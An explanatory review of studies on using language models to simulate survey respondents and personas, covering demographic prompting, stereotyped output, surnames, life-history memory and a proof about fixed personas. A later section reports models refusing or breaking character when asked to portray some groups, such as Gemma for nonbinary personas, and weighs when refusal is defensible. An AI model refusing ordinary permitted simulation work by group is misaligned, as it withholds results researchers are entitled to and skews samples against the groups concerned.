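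Including demographic facts in the prompt also reduces participants' privacy. Four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of the Pew participants, and the eight earlier answers singled out 18%, but together they singled out 90%. Since the organization already holds the records, it can sort simulated answers by group without showing the model any demographic facts. Wang, Shan and Ku recommend including only the attributes that define the groups a study will compare, and testing them first on questions that people have already answered.

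### Which attributes improve the match

Other attributes may be more useful in a persona than demographic ones. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) built personas from four American and German surveys. Each persona had five attributes, which could be demographic facts, opinions or behavior. Six open models then answered 20 questions per survey. People mostly agreed on half of these questions and were divided on the other half.

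For questions with unordered answers, the researchers measured disagreement by normalized entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i, and n is the number of possible answers. An even split on a yes-or-no question scores 1, and a split of 95% to 5% scores about 0.29.

With personas, the models came closer to the real distribution on divisive questions than on the others, and the reverse was true without personas. This makes sense because a model's default answer is often the majority's, so when nearly everyone agrees, a persona mostly adds a chance of error.

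Attributes that correlated with the answers in survey data worked better than those the models chose. The comparison was uneven because the models saw only the wording of the questions. The models were also inconsistent. On average, even the largest one named the same attribute as most important in only 58% of runs. Still, the result is a reason for caution about picking race or gender by intuition.

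The study compared only overall distributions, so some of the improvement may have come from varying the prompts rather than from giving each simulated person the right attributes. In the audit, using another person's record improved such distributions about as much as using the correct one. Repeating the study with shuffled personas would show how much the attributes contributed.

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, suggest choosing groups by what limits people's behavior. To predict who will shift electric car charging to hours when renewable power is plentiful, they would first ask whether a household has its own charging point. That is more informative than age or race and doesn't suggest that the difference is innate. Some of them work for Artificial Societies, a company in the field,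 but their proposal would make synthetic research harder to validate.

### How the answer depends on the purpose

A prompt asking what it is like to be a woman in America has to mention identity, so the choice is whether to ask a model at all. The case against asking one is strongest for questions like this. Someone might still use a model to try out interview questions before meeting participants. Kutzner and colleagues would want even that use checked against answers from people in each relevant group, including how much those answers vary and how they change with the wording.

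Whether a pollster should include identity in the prompt depends on the result they need. Adding real people's demographic records does little to improve an estimate of national opinion. Comparing Catholics with atheists requires identity labels, but models get such comparisons wrong so often that the pollster also needs some human answers to the new question.

Identity prompts have less to offer in subjective labelling. In earlier work that Fröhling and colleagues review, personal attributes usually explained less than 10% of the variation in how people labelled text. Other studies they cite found that personas worked best when human labellers mostly agreed, the opposite of the survey result. Identity prompts may therefore help least with disputed messages, where a developer most wants several points of view. Even a developer whose dataset is too expensive to label by hand should check whether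 adding an identity improves the labels.

Someone who wants more varied ideas should start with prompts that name no demographic group. If a designer is worried that a design will fail blind users, it makes more sense to ask the model how it could fail them than to ask the model to pretend to be blind. The reply may still contain stereotypes, but it isn't written as a blind person's testimony, and the designer can show it to blind users and ask what it gets wrong.

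## What reduces essentialized output

Someone who only wants varied ideas can leave demographic labels out of the prompt, but researchers studying a particular group have to tell the model whom to portray. The easiest remedy is to reword the prompt. Giving the model more information about each person takes more work, and in some cases it may be better for the model to refuse.

### Labels, surnames and interviews

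Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers that simulate people with language models and sorted their prompts by how they assign the role and how they convey the identity. A prompt can assign the role by addressing the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asking it to think of such a person, or showing it an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about gender and race. It can convey the identity with a label, a survey-style category ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". These options combine into nine types of prompt. The papers mostly used labels and direct address. Only four used names, and four used the interview format.

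The researchers tested all nine types on five open models, using 15 groups that each combined one of five racial or ethnic categories with one of three genders. The models wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios for each group and wording. For eight of the groups, they also answered 100 Pew survey questions.

As in *Marked Personas*, the researchers counted the words that distinguished each group from the default groups. Surnames and interviews both lowered the count in every model.

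| Model | Distinctive words per group with a label and direct instruction | Change with a surname | Change with an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5 | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3 | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 9.9 | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.0 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35.5 | −18.9 | −15.3 |

These are estimates from the study's regression. The first column is for self-descriptions of an average group, and the changes are averaged over self-descriptions and bios. Using a surname removed roughly half the distinctive words in each model. Survey-style categories helped less, and asking the model to think of a person had no consistent effect.

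Surnames also made the texts more varied in all five models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average distance in meaning between two texts rose by 0.068 from about 0.24. The interview format increased variety significantly in only three models. Using ten surnames per racial group might itself have added variety, but the results were very similar when the researchers measured each surname's texts separately.

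The interview result for Gemma is less certain. For some combinations of group and prompt, up to 100% of its texts were refusals or descriptions of itself as an AI, especially in interviews and for nonbinary personas. The researchers removed these texts before counting. Fewer words pass the significance threshold when there is less text, so the removals may explain part of Gemma's improvement. Llama-3.3-70B and the two OLMo models produced such texts at most 2.4% of the time, so this problem hardly affects their results.

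Even with surnames, the texts contained traces of the group. For Llama-3.3-70B's texts, a classifier's accuracy at recognizing a group fell from nearly 1 to about 0.96, still above the roughly 0.93 it would score by always answering "no".

For the survey questions, the researchers measured how far a model's distribution of answers would have to move to match the real group's. The interview format reduced this distance significantly in four models, but by no more than 0.019. In OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate model, the distance was about 0.14 with direct instructions and 0.12 with an interview that used labels or categories. Random answers scored 0.25. Surnames improved the match in one model, worsened it slightly in another and made no significant difference in the rest. The paper recommends both interviews and surnames for better representation, but its results favor surnames for free text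 and interviews with labels for survey answers.

The smallest OLMo model did best overall, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma did worst. On 88% of survey prompts, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single answer a probability above 0.999. This was often the answer most of the group chose, but the model gave almost no probability to the answers chosen by other members. Model size may not explain the ranking, since the two OLMo models had nearly the same number of distinctive words although one is more than four times the size of the other. The study also included no leading commercial model.

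### English prompts with Spanish answers

The prompt's wording had its largest effect on the language of the responses. When an English prompt told the model to think of a Hispanic person living in the United States, 98.8% of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions and 69.5% of Gemma's were not in English. When the prompt used surnames such as Garcia and Lopez instead, the share was at most 0.2% in any model. Interview prompts with labels stopped the switching in four models, but Llama-3.1-8B still switched in 12.6% of cases.

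Lutz and colleagues treat any language switch as a sign of the perpetual foreigner stereotype. That is too strict for a single text, because many Hispanic Americans mix Spanish and English in a social media bio. But nearly all of them would answer an English question in English at least some of the time, so a switching rate of 98.8% is clearly unrealistic.

### What a name brings with it

When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson used names instead of identity labels, answers for Black personas often moved closer to what real group members wrote. However, they also changed the rest of the instruction. With a label, they told the model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black man living in America, whereas with a name, they told it that it was Darnell Pierre and should speak exactly like him.

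A separate check suggests that the style of wording could matter for some models. The researchers asked models to answer as Black women and say where they liked to vacation, using a label in both styles. The style clearly changed GPT-3.5's answers and slightly changed Llama-2's, but made little difference to GPT-4's. GPT-4's improvement is therefore better evidence that names help.

Names also carry stereotypes. The models that usually made Maria the struggling student had only her name as a cue, and most of the models in Törnberg's study were less likely to call people with Asian names leaders. Using a surname may stop a persona from talking about heritage in every sentence without changing the role the model gives her in a story.

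A model can also associate a name with a different group than researchers intended. Lutz and colleagues used Jeanbaptiste as a Black surname because people with that name in the United States are mostly Black, but one model responded with a description of a history enthusiast from Paris. Other surnames on their list, such as Diallo and Mensah, are West African. Surnames that strongly suggest a Black American probably over-represent immigrant families, since many Black Americans share surnames with white Americans.

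Using names or titles to suggest identity can't help with every group. The title "Mx." can suggest that someone is nonbinary, but no name or title suggests that someone is blind.

### Reminders and random sampling

A developer might ask the model not to reduce people to their identity. In the vacation test, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also added a reminder that being a Black woman was "only one part of your identity", and the answers largely overlapped with those given without it. One harmless question about one group is a weak test, though, because the original answers may have had little wrong with them.

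Hexi Wang and colleagues tested a longer warning on survey questions. They told models not to assume that one demographic attribute determines another, and to preserve uncertainty when information was missing. With this warning, the variety within groups was further from that of real people in two of three models.

Raising the temperature makes sampling more random but doesn't give the model new information about the group. At a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4's answers were still less varied than people's on all four of Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's measures, and at 1.4 its text was incoherent.

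### A life history for each simulated person

A demographic profile leaves out most of what has happened to a person. LifeMem, a system that Hexi Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, is meant to add this history. It uses 15 annual rounds of Understanding Society, a British household survey. GPT-3.5 turns each respondent's answers about work, health, family and money into short second-person statements.

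The system uses these statements in two ways. When a question comes up in round t, LifeMem looks for relevant events and scores an event from round r as:

score = similarity between question and event × 0.9^(t − r)

The five events with the highest scores go into the prompt. An event from last year with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.54, while one from ten years ago with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.31. Old events can still appear if nothing recent is relevant.

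LifeMem also gives each simulated person an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main model stays fixed. After each round, it trains the adapter on the person's new events and up to four older ones, which helps the adapter retain what it learned earlier. Two people with identical profiles therefore end up with slightly different models.

To measure variety, the researchers calculated the chance that two people from the same demographic group give different answers, then compared real people with simulated ones. If six out of ten real people say yes and four say no, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the chance is 0.53. If nine of their ten simulated counterparts say yes, the chance is 0.20, a gap of 0.33. The table shows the average gap for 100 respondents, so lower figures are better.

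| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.556 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| Profile | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Profile and warning against stereotypes | 0.407 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| Profile and events from other people's lives | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| Profile and as much of the full history as fits | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.298 |
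| LifeMem | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.252 |

The first row shows roughly how varied real groups are. The researchers turned off random sampling, so a model that knew nothing about the respondents gave them all the same answer, and the gap equaled the full variation among the human answers. Compared with that row, a profile closed 31% to 38% of the gap and LifeMem closed 48% to 60%. LifeMem also did better on average when the researchers added two more samples of 100 people. Removing either the retrieved events or the adapters widened the gap in all three models.

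Events borrowed at random from other respondents produced between a third and just under half of LifeMem's gain over a profile, so some of the improvement didn't depend on using the right person's life. Any set of different details will make simulated people differ from one another. Strangers' records likewise improved the overall distribution of answers in the audit of simulated Pew participants. The rest of LifeMem's gain suggests that a person's own history also helps, but the study doesn't report how often each simulated person gave the real person's answer.

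The researchers first showed that a model separated social classes more sharply than real answers do, but they did not repeat that comparison with LifeMem. They showed that LifeMem made members of a group less alike, but did not show that it reduced the differences between groups to a realistic size. They also did not test free text, where stock praise and talk of heritage appear.

LifeMem needs little computing time, but its data are hard to get. Updating an adapter took 2.6 seconds per person per round, and answering a question took about 155 milliseconds, compared with 71 using a profile and 318 using the full history. Only 14,104 people appeared in all 15 rounds, and people who stay in a survey that long may be unusually settled. The researchers have also not released the adapters, because they might memorize private information.

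### Interviews and richer profiles

Joon Sung Park and colleagues obtained personal detail more quickly by interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each and giving the transcripts to a model. These transcripts contain what people said about their own lives, whereas the interview format that Lutz and colleagues tested only changes the layout of a few demographic facts.

*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reports that the simulations scored 83% on General Social Survey questions, slightly below the 85% that other papers cite. The score is relative to people's own consistency, so a simulation that gets 66% of answers right scores 83% if the participant repeats their own answers 80% of the time. The result is good evidence that transcripts contain useful information about individuals, but a high score doesn't show that the simulations vary as much as people do within a group.

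More detail can also make a simulation worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style, background and other details. The study asked each persona for opinions on subjects such as advertising and recorded the model's internal activations. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as the descriptions grew.

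The smaller distance, which the researchers call a collapse, could be an improvement, because models often exaggerate differences between demographic groups. The researchers' marketing test is better evidence of whether the simulation got worse. Personas with only an age and gender predicted people's behavior with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% for profiles defined by experts.

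That comparison changed both the kind and the amount of information. A marketing profile describes the customer a company hopes to reach, who may not resemble anyone in the data. LifeMem and the interviews used facts about real individuals, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Real facts aren't always enough, though. Suchecki and Florès gave models 31 true attributes of each participant, and the answers were still far too predictable. Designers have little reason to expect a better simulation from adding a hobby and a career goal to a stock persona.

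### A proof about fixed personas

Harry and Feng argue that most richer personas share a more basic flaw, because they are usually fixed descriptions and people act differently in different settings. A resident who ignores a flood warning texted by the city may leave at once when a neighbor knocks on the door. Describing that resident as someone who "distrusts authorities" turns a response to one kind of messenger into a permanent trait, which is close to what an essentialist does with a group.

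Their proof concerns how a particular person changes between settings, beyond what is typical of that person or that setting. Let Y be someone's behavior in one setting. The relevant part is:

R = Y − (person's average) − (setting's average) + (overall average)

Suppose Ana's talkativeness is 4 with friends and 2 at work, and Ben's is 3 in both places. Ana and Ben each average 3, and their combined average is 3.5 with friends and 2.5 at work. Ana's R with friends is 4 − 3 − 3.5 + 3, or 0.5, and Ben's is −0.5. Harry and Feng then remove any part of R that is typical of people of the same general type, which leaves Δ, the part specific to the individual.

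A fixed-persona system gives the model a persona and a setting, and the model adds some random variation. Its output can therefore match Δ only if the persona or the setting carries information about it. The proof assumes that neither does:

- Given someone's type and demographics, the persona reveals nothing more about Δ.
- Given the same facts, the setting in which someone appears reveals nothing more about Δ either.

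The result also requires some technical conditions, such as random variation that is independent of the real person. When all the conditions hold, the covariance between the system's R and the real person's Δ is exactly zero, so the system can't reproduce what is specific to the individual, however large the model is.

The first assumption is reasonable for a persona made of a few demographic labels. It is doubtful for an interview, in which Ana might mention that she is quiet at work but talks all evening with friends. Her transcript is fixed, but it describes how her behavior varies by setting. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's behavior in several settings would break the assumption. Their claim that the limit holds for any level of detail is therefore misleading, because the proof excludes the details that would help.

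The second assumption holds when researchers assign settings at random. It is weaker for social media, where people choose which forums to join, and that choice may reflect how they behave there.

Harry and Feng also prove a version for assumptions that hold only approximately. If the persona and the setting leak at most ε₁ and ε₂ units of information about Δ, and neither R nor Δ can exceed M in size, then:

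|covariance| ≤ 4M² √[(ε₁ + ε₂)/2]

This bound is loose. The covariance can never exceed M², and the formula already reaches M² when the combined leak is only 0.125. Above that, the bound rules out nothing, so it is little help with a detailed interview.

The proposed alternative stores a person's traits and a set of possible identities, such as parent or employee, and uses the setting to choose which identity the model acts out. But the stored traits and identities are also fixed. If they contain nothing about how the person differs from others of the same type, the proof's argument applies to this design too. The proof is therefore best understood as a result about missing information rather than about whether a description changes.

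Their experiments fit this reading. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to simulate 1,667 Reddit users who had each posted in three forums. Stable differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in the real personality scores. In the simulated scores, they accounted for 91% with a fixed persona, 80% when the prompt also named the forum, and about 29% with the new design. The new design did not reproduce individuals any better. Its average correlation with the real Δ was 0.004, compared with 0.026 for fixed personas, and both are too small to distinguish with this test.

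The other experiment simulated a published survey in which 829 Black adults in the United States rated advertisements for a clinical trial. The new design correctly produced lower ratings from simulated people who distrusted the healthcare system. But it missed that survey respondents with high or low trust tended to like an advertisement about blood pressure less than those in between did. A fixed persona matched the direction of five of the six published effects, but none after the researchers added one sentence about the advertisement's theme, so the original match is poor evidence that the simulation captured how trust works.

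### Refusing to speak for a group

A model can also refuse to write as a member of the group. In the study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, GPT-4 sometimes replied that, as an AI, it could not give a firsthand account of being a white man. Each model refused fewer than 5% of the time, and the researchers repeated the refused prompts until they got an answer, to give the models the benefit of the doubt. Lutz and colleagues discarded refusals. Neither study tested whether refusing left users better informed.

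Refusal makes the most sense for questions about what it is like to belong to a group, because the model then produces no false testimony for anyone to quote. But the user gets no answer, and may just rephrase the question. A model asked what it is like to be blind could reduce this problem by pointing to things that blind people have written instead of pretending to be blind.

Refusal in a simulated survey is harder to defend if it depends on the persona's group. Gemma broke character most often for nonbinary personas, so a researcher who deleted those answers could end up with a sample that included hardly any nonbinary people. That sample would contain fewer stereotypes but still misrepresent the population. A developer who wants a model to refuse should have it refuse certain types of question, regardless of which group the prompt names.

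### Review by members of the group

Members of a group can recognize mistakes that a word count misses, such as the assumption that every nonbinary person uses "they". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that lived experience gives people authority over how others describe them, but they did not test whether having group members review a model's output improves it. The closest example of such a review is in the study of personas with Down syndrome, where the ten reviewers were caregivers and professionals.

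Harry and Feng based the possible identities for their simulated Black adults on earlier research on health and clinical trials, then had three separate sessions of Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. The design passed the researchers' own checks only on its fourth version, and it still failed to reproduce the survey's main pattern. They acknowledge that three sessions of one model are not independent reviewers and could share a bias, and they conclude that simulation should not replace contact with the community.

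Human reviewers have limits too. They need to see whole sets of answers, because a single description can be believable even when the set is repetitive. Reviewers from the same group will also disagree, because their lives and politics differ, so unanimous approval from a panel of three may only mean that the company chose similar people.

The instructions given to reviewers also matter. If a company asks blind people only how to make its simulated blind user more realistic, they have no chance to say that the company should test the product with blind people.
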